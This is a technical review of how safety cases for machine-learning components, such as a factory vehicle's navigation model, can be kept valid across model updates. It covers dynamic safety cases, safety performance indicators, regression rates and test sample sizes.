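The developer runs the agreed tests itself and decides whether an update has passed. Some developers now give part of this work to a language model, known as a "judge", which grades other models' answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) examines what happens when developers use a judge's scores to choose which version reaches patients.

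Part of the difficulty is that a version can score highest by chance. If a developer trains 20 equally good versions and chance moves each score by about one point, the highest score will typically be about 1.9 points above the average. Testing that version again on separate data would show that it is no better than the others.

The harder problem arises when the same judge is used to select a version and to grade the fresh test. If the judge gives higher scores to long, confident answers, it will select a version that produces them, then approve that version for the same reason. A second judge from another company may not help, because models from different companies can make the same errors.

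FDA's guidance requires a justified standard for correct answers but does not specify how accurate a judge must be. The 2026 discussion paper calls for independent judges but does not specify what evidence an update needs if a judge selected it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each such update, as part of the modification protocol. Nobody has yet tested whether this is practical, and 19 of the paper's 66 references are preprints. The evaluation would also reduce the time saved by the plan, since clinicians would have to grade answers before each release.

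## The view that the safety case should be linked to live evidence

A developer with an agreed plan can release a new model every month, but somebody has to revise the safety case each time. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic literature review, found that industry still does this by hand, which is expensive and leads to mistakes. The safety case also goes out of date between releases. If a manager adds a night shift or a scanner misses its annual test, the document still describes the factory as it was before.

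Much of the information that would reveal this is already on a computer. The vehicles record which model version they run and when the scanner stops them, and the maintenance system holds the test dates. Some engineers therefore want software to link each claim to the records it depends on. The result is usually called a "dynamic safety case". Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, credit the term, which dates from 2015, to Denney, Pai and Habli.

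### Following a challenge through the argument

The idea of following links through a safety case dates back to at least 2001, when Kelly and McDermid set out a method in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* for working out how a change affects an argument drawn in GSN. Safety engineers at Rolls-Royce had told them that it was hard to recognise which changes mattered and to trace their indirect effects.

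Some of these changes involve no engineering. British trains had a buzzer that warned drivers of danger at a signal. If it sounded too often, drivers might learn to cancel it without thinking. The equipment would still work, but the safety case's assumption that drivers respond to the warning would no longer be true.

The method has five steps:

1. Recognise the challenge, such as a new regulation, a design change or unexpected failures in service.
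2. Put a cross on the goal, context or solution that it affects.
3. Follow the arrows. A challenge to a solution spreads up to every goal that relies on it. A challenge to a context spreads down to everything argued within it.
4. Choose a repair. The engineer might weaken the claim, narrow the context or find more evidence.
5. Repair the argument from the highest damaged claim down to the evidence.

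A repair can damage another part of the argument, so the engineer may have to go round several times.

Kelly and McDermid demonstrate this on the computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor, which must respond in under five seconds. One branch of the argument relies on a code analysis that gives a worst-case response time of 2.7 seconds, and another relies on tests. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. They mark the timing results with a cross, then the 2.7-second claim, and possibly the five-second claim above it. The tests still support the five-second claim, so the engineers can rerun the analysis on a corrected tool. If the new answer were 2.9 seconds, they would restate the lower claim and keep the upper one unchanged.

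The separate tests and the gap between 2.9 and five seconds stopped the damage there. Kelly and McDermid compare such a margin to a car's crumple zone. The factory has no such margin for H-04, the hazard of an undetected person, because its claim of one collision in 100,000 years only just meets the target. Any damage to the argument below that claim therefore reaches the top claim of the safety case.

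The rules are deliberately pessimistic and mark everything a change might affect. An engineer then decides which marks matter, and Kelly and McDermid advise recording the reasons for dismissing the others. They thought software was essential for all but trivial examples, but that it should only prompt the engineer.

### Evidence that a computer can check

In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022), Cheng, Doan and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS and Siemens wanted software to do some of the judging as well. Their example is a factory vehicle whose emergency brake relies on a learned vision model. A vehicle that is safe on one shop floor may not be safe on another with narrower corridors or faster vehicles.

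They turn each piece of evidence or assumption into either a measurement or a logical formula, which a computer can evaluate as true or false. One claim in their safety case was that false detections only hurt performance. If the model sees an obstacle that isn't there, the vehicle stops unnecessarily, which is harmless only if nothing hits it from behind, so they wrote a formula for that condition. The formula requires, roughly, that whenever the model reports an object that does not exist, the combined sensors agree that something is close in front, and whatever is behind the vehicle is at least its own maximum braking distance away, then the gap behind stays above zero until the vehicle has had time to stop.

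Cheng and colleagues describe the formula as a substantial simplification, and a factory would need to tighten it. Suppose a tug follows the vehicle at 1.5 metres per second, and its driver takes a second to react and then slows at 1 metre per second squared. The tug needs 1.125 metres to brake, or 2.625 metres including the reaction. The vehicle brakes from 1.2 metres per second at 0.8 metres per second squared, so it stops in 1.5 seconds and 0.9 metres. If the tug starts 1.5 metres behind, the gap is longer than the tug's braking distance and is still open when the vehicle stops. The formula is therefore true, but the tug hits the vehicle a third of a second later. Including the distance travelled during the driver's reaction in the braking distance would fix this.

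Someone also has to measure whether tug drivers keep their distance, because an "if A, then B" formula is true whenever A is false. This formula would therefore stay true even if a tug were half a metre behind the vehicle.

Each part of a formula carries semantic tags, which are short labels for its subject. The tags for this one include "rear-agent", "braking distance" and "false positive". If the factory buys heavier tugs, an engineer can search the database for "braking distance" and get every piece of evidence with that tag. Where the formula contains numbers, the software can substitute the new ones and check whether it still holds.

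The response depends on what the search finds. The examples in the last column apply the approach to the factory:

| Result | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All the evidence still holds | Change the stored values and close the task | The camera goes from 10 to 20 frames a second. At 1.2 metres per second, the vehicle travels at most 6 centimetres between frames instead of 12 |
| Some evidence fails, but more work could restore it | Collect data, retrain or retest until it holds | The vehicles move to a hall with narrower aisles |
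| The argument no longer fits the system | People rebuild that part of the argument | The supplier replaces a model that draws boxes round objects with one that labels every pixel, which makes different kinds of error |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that even in the easiest case, the team might repeat some tests to guard against possible gaps in the argument. For example, a faster camera could overload the onboard computer, a risk the distance calculation leaves out.

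They built only a research prototype. It displays the GSN diagram, takes some results from a neural network testing tool, and turns evidence red when it becomes invalid. They give no figures for how many affected items it finds or misses. They consider the method particularly suitable for early prototypes, whose design is still changing.

### Indicators from vehicles in service

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, links claims in the safety case to data from products in use. It requires safety performance indicators, each of which attaches a measurement and a threshold to a claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and someone has to investigate.

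Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators are meant to warn of harm before it happens, and the standard does not allow a developer to rely on lagging indicators alone. The leading indicators that Ratiu and colleagues mention include unexpected activation of a fail-safe. The factory's weekly miss count is another.

UL 4600 also requires developers to record which version of a component each measurement came from. Suppose two of the 40 vehicles are trying out a new model that misses five people per 1,000 encounters, while the other 38 still miss one. The fleet average is then 1.2 misses per 1,000, well below the factory's limit of three, so only a separate count for the new model would show that it exceeds the limit. Even then, the two vehicles together might meet people only 250 times in a week, so the count would include only one or two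 misses.

When an indicator crosses its threshold, the response depends on how much the risk has risen. Operators can slow the vehicles, keep them out of certain areas or take the whole fleet out of service while engineers look for the cause.

A threshold can show that a claim has failed, but a long run of good results leaves an ordinary safety case unchanged. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) attaches a numerical opinion to each claim so that evidence can raise or lower confidence in it. The opinion is made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Belief is the number of successes divided by the total number of successes and failures, plus two. In the paper's example, a model that detects traffic cones at roadworks found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief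 of 0.043 and an uncertainty of about 0.001. Herd and Heinemann then add some uncertainty by hand, because the test data may not be as good as it looks.

Results from driving then change the opinion. Adding them to the old totals would make the safety case slow to react, since ten more misses would lower the expected detection rate only from 95.6% to 95.2%. Herd and Heinemann instead raise confidence gradually while the indicator holds and cut it immediately when it is violated. They accept that this departs from the normal rules of probability. The factory could use such a score to decide when to review a claim, but should not use it to calculate collisions per year.

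The method has been tested only in a simulator, which supplies the true position of every cone. A real vehicle doesn't have this information, so the factory would have to rely on scanner stops or on staff checking recordings. The method also counts each video frame as a separate success. If a vehicle detects one crouching worker for three seconds at 30 frames a second, it records 90 successes, and its uncertainty drops to about 2%. If the factory counted this as one encounter, which is closer to the truth, the uncertainty would be 67%.

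### Putting the safety case into the release process

Live links are useful only if an organisation has a way to act on them. The safety case templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote at Adelard for Dstl include one for change over time. Its purpose is to argue that a system will stay safe after its first release, and it rests on three claims:

- The changes that everyone has agreed on are adequate.
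- Engineers will make and deploy them correctly.
- The organisation's arrangements for handling change are adequate, and can themselves change.

The third claim covers responding to changes at different speeds, from a failed component that needs immediate attention to a new law that takes years to arrive. It also requires staff to look actively for changes, for instance by comparing incident reports with the hazard log's assumptions about how often a hazard occurs.

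Like the factory's plan for routine retraining, the template calls for releasing an update to a few systems first. Different versions will then be working side by side, and the safety case has to show that they are safe together. For example, a factory vehicle running the new model might rely on other vehicles to give way at a junction where those running the old model never do.

The template includes a table of defeaters, which are reasons for doubting the argument, and ways to answer them. One defeater is that changes may come too often for the process to capture. The suggested answer is to keep a safety monitor around the learned component and to define in advance the range within which its settings may change. Some doubts will remain after retesting, and Bloomfield and colleagues leave these visible in the diagram.

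The safe.trAIn project on driverless regional trains designed a release process that gathers the evidence as it goes. Conventional railway software may wait months or years between updates because reassessment takes so long. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, expect a learned model to need updating far more often. In their process, each new version passes through these stages:

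1. Developers test the model alone on a set of verification data.
2. They combine it with the rest of the software and run it in a simulated railway.
3. They run it on the train's own computer with real sensors.
4. The train carries it in "shadow mode", in which it processes real scenes but controls nothing.
5. It controls the train on test tracks.
6. Independent assessors review the safety case, and only then does the version go into service.

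Test results go into a GSN safety case as developers produce them, so the assessors start with a current document. In service, the train monitors for conditions unlike its training data, enters a safe state if necessary, and sends the data back for the next version. Zeller and colleagues outline this process but leave many problems open, including how to automate the simulator tests. They also say some work, such as designing the system's architecture, cannot be automated.

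In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) add a way to handle claims that nobody can settle before release. They mark such a claim "deferred evidence" and attach a description of what to monitor and an estimate of what the evidence will cost to produce. If a monitor finds a violation in service, or confidence falls below a set level such as 0.95, the software marks the claim "reopened".

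After a change, an analysis sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers plan new evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims, starting with evidence that is easy to gather or critical to safety. Software can rerun mathematical checks automatically, and people handle the complicated or high-stakes claims. Once a claim has its new evidence, it gets a new version number.

So far they have built only the part that works before release. Their example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store, slows down at one radiation level and stops at a higher one. The program PRISM calculates the probability that a mission succeeds or fails. If an engineer changes the properties PRISM checks, or if PRISM's results change, a plug-in rewrites the corresponding part of the safety argument. Results from the other checking tool still have to be linked by hand. The rewritten argument will agree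 with the mathematical model, but somebody still has to show that the model describes the real robot.

A fleet may also include different kinds of vehicle. With two makes of lidar, two onboard computers and an optional lifting platform, the factory would have eight. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, developed a formal method that keeps one safety case for the whole family and works out which parts become outdated for which variants, and they demonstrated it on a family of medical devices. Using this method, the factory would reopen claims about a change to one make of lidar only for the vehicles that carry it. But the method needs precise models of the products, which a factory is unlikely to have for a navigation model.

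### From the hazard analysis to the claims

Live data can also show that the hazard analysis is wrong. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, therefore tie their indicators to the risk assessment behind the safety case. In their example of an aircraft taxiing autonomously, engineers use measurements from operation to revise the estimated risk. Denney and Pai also outline a test for whether a set of indicators is consistent with the safety case.

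For this to work, each element of the hazard analysis needs a link to a claim, assumption or piece of evidence. The factory's links might look like this:

| In the hazard analysis | In the safety case | Live record | When to reopen the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-04 and its causes | Goal that the risk from H-04 is tolerable | Hazard log | Someone adds a cause or changes the severity |
| Dangerous navigation errors: 0.1 per vehicle per year | Assumption about drift | Logs of the protection layers | The fleet's count for the year reaches nine |
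| Scanner's chance of failing | Claim that the scanner stops the vehicle | Maintenance system | A scanner fails its test, or the test is overdue |
| Stopping distance at 1.2 metres per second | Assumption about speed | Vehicle settings | Any vehicle has a higher limit |
| Model misses a crouching person | Detection test report | Model version on each vehicle | A vehicle runs a version that the report does not cover |

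The last two rows are the easiest to automate, because a computer only has to compare a setting or version number with the approved one, which requires no judgement about safety. They are perhaps also the most useful, because they would catch an update that a supplier installed without telling anyone.

A large fault tree may have hundreds of basic events, too many to monitor closely. *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases* recommends finding the events where the smallest change would make the system miss its reliability target. Engineers then write a "contract" that connects each of these events to the part of the argument that depends on it.

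For example, suppose the scanner's protection fails if the scanner has a hidden fault (probability 0.01) or its relay sticks (0.0001), and the safety case allows a total of 0.02. The relay's failure probability could increase 100-fold before the total exceeded the limit, but doubling the scanner's fault probability would exceed it. The contract should therefore cover the scanner's fault rate. If maintenance staff then find more hidden faults than expected, they can use the contract to go directly to the claim that needs revising.

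The links can also start from other kinds of hazard analysis. In STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), a team asks what would happen if each command in a system were missing, wrong, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time, and records the hazards that could result. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) argues that the results can supply claims for a safety case or help check an existing one for gaps. In the factory, "the stop command arrives too late" would link to the claim about stopping distance, so a slower relay would require a review of that claim.

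### Language models that search for evidence and draft arguments

These links take a lot of work to create, and most existing safety cases consist of long documents that people wrote for other people to read. AtkinsRéalis, an engineering company, searches them with a tool that uses language models. Its staff described the tool to Powell in an interview for BCS, the UK's professional body for computing. The tool looks through design documents and operating procedures for evidence that supports each claim, and reports when it finds none. It doesn't write the safety case or decide whether a claim holds.

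The company says that safety engineers report saving about 20% of their time. It tested the tool against completed safety cases, beginning with mocked-up nuclear ones, but gives no error rate in the interview. Without an error rate, the saving is hard to judge, because engineers can also save time by missing problems, such as a report that covers the wrong version of a model.

A tool that looks for claims that have lost their evidence can miss some of them and wrongly flag other claims, and both error rates matter. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 claims in a safety case have lost their evidence. A tool that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others will produce 67 warnings, 18 of them genuine. An engineer can read 67 claims much faster than 1,000, but the tool will have missed two unsupported claims, and the engineer may now be less likely to look for them. A company could measure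 both rates by removing or altering evidence in a copy of a finished safety case. As with the scanner's stopping trials, the tool would have to catch 299 out of 299 unsupported claims to support a claim that it misses fewer than one in 100.

Drafting is riskier than searching, because a language model can produce a fluent argument for a false claim. Mylius reports that Graydon and Lehman concluded in 2025 that people should treat writing safety arguments with language models as experimental until research shows that it works. Mylius is more hopeful about newer models, and thinks a hazard analysis with small, documented steps would be easier to share with them and to check afterwards. Until someone publishes error rates for a drafting tool, the factory should restrict language models to jobs where an engineer can check the answer quickly, such as finding the report that supports a claim.

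### Green indicators and false assumptions

Critics of live safety cases worry that people will trust a safety case because all its indicators are green. Ratiu and colleagues admit that a claim can be false while its indicator is fine, although a violated indicator does mean that the claim is false. The factory's miss count has this problem because it leaves out people above the scanner's beam. If a new model stopped detecting those people, the count would not change, and it might even fall if the model had become better at detecting people on the floor.

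Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators themselves, using what they call meta-SPIs. One detects accidents that occur without warning from any lower-level indicator. Others detect violations that arrive faster than staff can analyse them, or that continue after engineers thought they had fixed the cause.

This helps an organisation learn, but the first of these checks triggers only after someone has been hurt. Near misses would give earlier warning if workers reported them, because a person who has to duck out of a vehicle's way knows something is wrong even when no sensor has recorded it. Ratiu and colleagues call their set of checks incomplete and have not yet validated it. A better defence is to write down beside each indicator what it cannot detect. The entry for the miss count would then list "people above the beam", giving the safety engineer a reason to test for them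 separately after every model update.

### Links that nobody recorded

A tag search finds only what someone thought to tag. For example, when the maintenance team wanted to raise the lidar, a search for "lidar mounting" would have returned the training data collected at the old height only if an engineer had already noticed the connection and tagged the data, and that engineer would have had little need for the search.

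Kelly and McDermid acknowledge a similar limit in GSN diagrams, which show how evidence supports claims but not how one piece of evidence depends on another. If a component's failure rates change, the fault tree built on them changes too, and the engineer has to know this before using the diagram.

Supporters can reply that paper records have the same gaps and are slower to search. In a database, engineers can also fix a missing link once for all later changes. After the lidar episode, the engineer can link "sensor height" to the training data, and the next search will find it. How well companies keep such links up to date is a separate question that matters for this view.

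Adding tags freely causes the opposite problem. *Safety Case Maintenance* found that existing methods already flag more of a safety case than a change affects. If a search for "lidar" returns 200 items and 190 are irrelevant, engineers will start to skim. Erring towards flagging too much is sensible for a rare, major change, but it becomes a burden with monthly updates.

### Automatic updates and independent review

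When a person revises a safety case, they have to reread at least part of it, and may notice that an old argument no longer makes sense. Software that replaces one test report with the next removes that opportunity. After a year of automatic updates, every number in the document could be current even though nobody had checked whether the tests were still the right ones.

All of these proposals still involve people. The railway process uses independent assessors before each release, someone is expected to approve the updated safety case in the Adelard template, and Abeywickrama and colleagues reserve high-stakes claims for manual work. But if versions arrive every few weeks with all their evidence in place, the assessors may end up like an overloaded change board, approving updates without reading them properly.

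The factory could let software withdraw support for a claim but never restore it. An overdue scanner test would automatically reopen the claim about that scanner and slow the vehicle down. Only a named engineer who had looked at the new test result could close the claim again. Herd and Heinemann's method would need to change to fit this rule, because it raises confidence whenever the indicator stays within its limit. A month within the limit may mean that the model is working well, or that half the staff were on holiday and the model had few people to detect.

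Under this rule, a faulty sensor could slow the fleet at two in the morning, when nobody on site has the authority to close the claim. The factory would have to put a qualified engineer on call or accept some lost production.

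## How much evidence survives a model update

After a factory retrains its navigation model, the safety engineer has to decide which reports in the safety case are still valid. Repeating all the assurance work would answer this, but it might take longer than the time between updates. Supporters of all five views prefer to repeat only part of the work, and each view relies on a different assumption about what an update can change.

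| View | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Existing change procedures are enough | Engineers can predict which behaviour an update affects, or can afford to retest everything the model does |
| The model needs its own safety argument | Evidence about requirements, data and training stays valid when the model changes |
| Safety should rest on conventional protection | The guard catches the new model's dangerous errors as reliably as the old one's, and they do not become much more frequent |
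| Changes should be agreed in advance | Tests chosen before anyone has built the new version will reveal its dangerous side effects |
| The safety case should use live evidence | Records from use show that a claim is false before someone gets hurt |

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that an update may need only local checks if the component still meets its "interface contract", the guarantees that the rest of the system relies on. It adds that researchers still have to develop rules for carrying evidence over. For the navigation model, the contract would have to include how often it fails to detect people and in which situations, so most of the work would be showing that the new version meets the contract.

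### Failures hidden by a better average

Suppose the factory runs the same 10,000 tests on both versions. The old model fails 100 and the new one fails 50, but the old one passed 30 of those 50. Retraining fixed 80 failures, left 20 and created 30. Software engineers call new failures like these 30 regressions, and machine learning researchers call them negative flips.

Whether the factory should release the new model depends on which hazards the 30 cases belong to. The engineer can find out in four steps:

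1. List the tests that the old model passed and the new one failed, repeating any whose result varies from run to run.
2. Follow the trace links from each test to its requirement and hazard, or query the safety case for them.
3. Work out whether the failure could cause the hazard in the whole vehicle.
4. Check whether the guard would catch it.

The third step matters because many errors are harmless. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a self-driving car approaching a stopped one. A missed detection counts as hazardous only inside a defined region of the image. The tracking software loses the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash, so a regression in a single video frame would have no effect.

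The factory's results might look like this:

| Failure | Hazard | Would the scanner help? | Old failures | Fixed | Regressions | New failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a person on the floor | H-04, undetected person | Yes | 60 | 50 | 8 | 18 |
| Brakes hard for a shadow | Sliding load | No | 38 | 29 | 15 | 24 |
| Misses a person leaning out of a rack | H-04, undetected person | No, they are above its beam | 2 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
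| Total | | | 100 | 80 | 30 | 50 |

Total failures have halved, but failures to detect people above the scanner's beam have risen from two to eight. The rise could be due to chance. If each of the eight results that changed in that row were equally likely to get better or worse, at least seven would get worse about one time in 28. The factory should test the model on more people leaning out of racks before releasing it.

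### Measured regression rates

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured regressions in image classifiers at Amazon. It compared two copies of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that differed only in their random starting values. Both copies classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but their results differed on 10.4%. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would turn correct classifications into errors on about 5.2% of the test images, even though overall accuracy would stay the same.

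Updates that add categories can also introduce errors on the old ones. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) trained an old model on half of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and a larger new model on all of them. The new model made fewer errors on the old categories, but on 6.14% of the test images it was wrong where the old model had been right. In a smaller demonstration, adding dogs interfered with the model's ability to recognise cats. A factory that teaches its model to recognise a new kind of trolley should therefore check that it still recognises people.

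Three studies from 2026 measured regressions in language models. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of models the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each, to separate real changes from random variation. Llama 3.1 was better than Llama 3 on average but worse at physics. Qwen 3 was reliably worse than Qwen 2.5 on 12.7% of questions, although chance could have produced that many.

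*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared five updates of small open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, running each item once per model. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) put 900 questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. It counted a regression only if the success rate on a question fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. Xu and Wu also shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see what chance alone would produce, and at least 95% of the shuffles contained no such changes.

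| Source | Update | Change in average | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Same image classifier, trained again | Error from 30.24% to 30.29% | 6.44% of images |
| Ricci and colleagues | Larger classifier with twice as many categories | Error on old categories from 25.55% to 22.32% | 6.14% of images |
| Cacioli | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Up 1.6 points | 10.3% of questions |
| Sheng and Lu | Qwen 2.5 to 3, school mathematics | Up 3.1 points | 2.6% of those the old model got right |
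| Sheng and Lu | Mistral 0.2 to 0.3, harder mathematics | Up 1.8 points | 55.2% of those the old model got right |
| Xu and Wu | GPT-5.4 to 5.5, following instructions | Up 1.9 points | 8.3% of questions |
| Xu and Wu | GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, olympiad mathematics | Down 4.1 points | 15.0% of questions |

These rates would greatly overestimate regressions in a mature safety component. A model's regressions cannot outnumber its failures, so a detector that fails once in 10,000 encounters can have regressed on at most one in 10,000. Most of the tests in the table were hard. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks where the models' answers varied, and Ricci and colleagues trained every model in the table's comparison from scratch, which they say produces the most regressions. The factory should not use these percentages, but the finding that a better average gives little information about which cases got worse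 still applies.

A single test run can also mislead. In Cacioli's Llama comparison, one run per question missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that database code from Anthropic's Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safety test the next. The paper suggests that the supplier may have made an unannounced change, but the trial was small and manual, so the difference could equally have been random variation.

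### From a component's regression to the system's

Supporters of guards and of existing procedures can reply that a regression in one component often does no harm to the whole system. For example, Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on following instructions under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower when the marking tolerated small differences in format. Such differences would not matter to a person reading the answer, but they could stop a program that expects an exact format.

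*RAGFlip* (2026) measured how errors pass from one component to the next in systems where a search component finds passages and a language model uses them to answer questions. After an upgrade to the search component, between 15% and 21% of that component's regressions turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

That is weak reassurance, because in most of the other cases the language model had also been wrong before the upgrade, so it had no correct answer to lose. Across the three upgrades, the model had answered 79 of the affected questions correctly beforehand, and it got 76 of those wrong afterwards. The rest of the system hardly compensated. A guard with its own sensors, such as the factory's scanner, should compensate better.

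### Preventing and predicting regressions

If developers could prevent regressions, much more of the old evidence would survive. Yan and colleagues proposed positive-congruent training, which penalizes the new model during training for departing from the old model's outputs. The penalty is larger on images that the old model got right. When they retrained the same classifier, the method cut regressions from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the overall error rate only slightly.

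Yan and colleagues' method was much less effective in the harder test by Ricci and colleagues, where its best version reduced regressions from 6.14% to 5.15%. Ricci and colleagues' own method, which also protects the old categories from being crowded out by new ones, reduced them to 3.49%. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) adds that Yan and colleagues did not design their method to prevent losses of robustness. An updated model might therefore stay accurate on ordinary images but become easier to fool.

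Changing less of the model does not solve the problem either. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) tried to repair a Fujitsu model that sorts pictures of cars into seven classes. Their tool altered at most a few hundred of the model's parameters, and they tried 66 combinations of settings. They repaired errors on front and rear views without causing new errors on other images of that kind, but could not do this for partly hidden cars. When they allowed no regressions in either the training or the test data, the tool typically repaired one image or none. They consider it inherently difficult to prevent regressions on untested images.

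Predicting regressions would also let engineers concentrate their tests on the cases most likely to have got worse. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, such as the old model's low confidence in its answer. On their main multiple-choice test, the old model was less confident about a question that regressed than about one that did not in 74% to 84% of comparisons. On programming tasks this fell to between 44% and 70%, where guessing would give 50%. No sign worked best for every task and update. An engineer who retested only the cases that were difficult for the old model would miss many regressions.

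### How many tests a new version needs

The alternative is to test the new model as if nobody knew anything about it. As with the scanner's stopping trials, the factory needs about 3/*p* independent tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the model's failure probability is below *p*. For a limit of one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 encounters, or about 47,000 in total if one of them is a failure.

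A busy hall with 5,000 encounters a week would take six weeks to reach 30,000, and a quiet hall with 500 a week would take more than a year. Monthly updates would need 360,000 encounters a year.

Results from the old model can reduce the work, though not the number of tests. Every failure of the new model is either a failure the old model shares or a regression. If the factory shows that the old model fails less than once in 20,000 encounters, and that regressions are also rarer than one in 20,000, then the new model fails less than once in 10,000. Each result takes about 60,000 encounters. Either result could be wrong, so confidence in the combined claim could be as low as 90%.

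The factory can reduce the checking staff must do by running both versions on 60,000 recorded encounters and having staff review only those where the responses differ, since a regression can occur only there. If the versions disagree once in 200 encounters, staff would check 300 recordings. But the recordings contain only what the vehicle's sensors captured with the old model driving. The new model might steer closer to the racks, and the comparison could miss this, so the factory also needs some tests with the new model driving.

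### Matching the operating domain

A model's failure rate depends on the mix of conditions it encounters. Suppose the new model fails once in 20,000 encounters in normal light and once in 1,000 in glare. If glare makes up 1% of the tests, the average is about one failure in 17,000, which meets a target of one in 10,000. In winter, when low sun through the loading door causes glare in 10% of encounters, the same model fails about once in 6,900 and misses the target.

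If the factory records results separately for each condition, it can recalculate the average when the mix of conditions changes, but it needs enough tests in each condition. A sample of 30,000 encounters with 1% glare includes only 300 in glare. If all 300 succeed, they support an upper limit of one in 100 on the failure rate, which is ten times the true rate in this example. The factory would have to stage extra tests in glare and then weight the results by how often glare occurs.

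Reusing the same tests for each release also weakens the result. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of important cases and past failures, which a team reruns whenever the model, its prompts or its documents change. These reruns are good for detecting old problems that have returned, but poor for estimating how often the model fails on new cases, because developers can train the next version to pass the fixed set.

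Repeated attempts make a pass weaker evidence of safety, even if nobody trains on the tests. A model that fails once in 10,000 encounters has about a 5% chance of passing 30,000 tests. If the developers try 14 such models and the results are independent, at least one is more likely than not to pass. The factory should use fresh tests for the final decision and record how many versions failed before one passed. A predetermined change control plan could require both.

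### York's Transfer Assurance proposal

Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues proposed a way to reuse part of a model's safety argument in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023). They start from York's six-stage AMLAS method. Current practice would require a developer to repeat all six stages after retraining, because nobody can predict how even a small change in the data will affect a model. They want the work to be proportionate to the change.

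Their inspiration is transfer learning, in which developers freeze large parts of a trained network and retrain only the rest. The proposal has three stages:

1. **Initial development.** The developer completes AMLAS, then creates monitors for the conditions that would invalidate the safety case. If the training data for a speech recogniser contained only adult voices, for example, a monitor should detect when someone else is speaking.
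2. **Change analysis.** A monitor raises an alarm or a developer asks for an update. People then assess its effect on the safety case. They may decide to restrict the system's use instead of retraining. If they do retrain, they choose a method that limits how much of the assurance work they will have to repeat.
3. **Redevelopment.** The developer retrains the model, repeats the affected parts of AMLAS, and updates the safety case and monitors.

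The example closest to the factory's situation is a model that must learn a new subclass of object, as it would if workers started crossing the hall on kick scooters. The developers would collect new images and correct any old ones that labelled a scooter as a trolley. They would have to justify how they collected the new data and show that the labels were accurate. Picardi and colleagues say that new assurance work on the historic data and the frozen parts of the model "may be unnecessary".

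The claim about historic data is plausible, as long as the old labels still mean the same thing. If an inspection found few errors in images of crouching people, that finding still holds after someone adds images of scooters. But the balance of the whole data set would need to be checked again.

The claim about frozen parts is weaker. A frozen layer produces the same output for the same input, so measurements of that layer alone remain correct. But the safety requirements apply to the model's final output, which also depends on the retrained layers. Ricci and colleagues froze all but the last layer of a pretrained image model, then retrained that layer and doubled the number of categories. Without any special training method, 7.08% of the test images regressed. Adding one subclass is a much smaller change and might cause fewer regressions, but the factory would have to test for that.

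Picardi and colleagues present the subclass as a short illustration, with no results from an actual update. They say they do not yet have a strategy for partial assurance of models that learn in steps, or guidance on when to collect data, relabel it or restrict the system's use. Their proposal reasonably identifies which evidence to look at first, but doesn't yet show that any of the model's performance evidence can be reused.

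### What to keep and what to repeat

For a routine retraining of the factory's model, the engineer could sort the evidence like this:

| Evidence | After the update | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| List of system hazards | Usually keep | The vehicle's job, speed and surroundings stay the same |
| Tests of the scanner and brakes | Usually keep | Neither has changed, and the model does not use the scanner's readings |
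| Inspection of old labels | Usually keep | The labels have the same meaning and nobody has edited them |
| Model performance in each condition | Repeat | Any case may have regressed |
| Robustness to dirt, glare and attacks | Repeat | Good results on ordinary images do not establish it |
| Speed and accuracy on the onboard computer | Repeat | The retrained model may respond differently there |
| Estimate of how often the scanner has to act | Repeat | The new model may make more dangerous errors, or different ones |
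| Adequacy of the training and test data | Use judgement | New images can change the balance, and the hall may have changed since staff collected the old ones |
| Reasons for choosing a metric or pass mark | Use judgement | They may not suit a new type of error |

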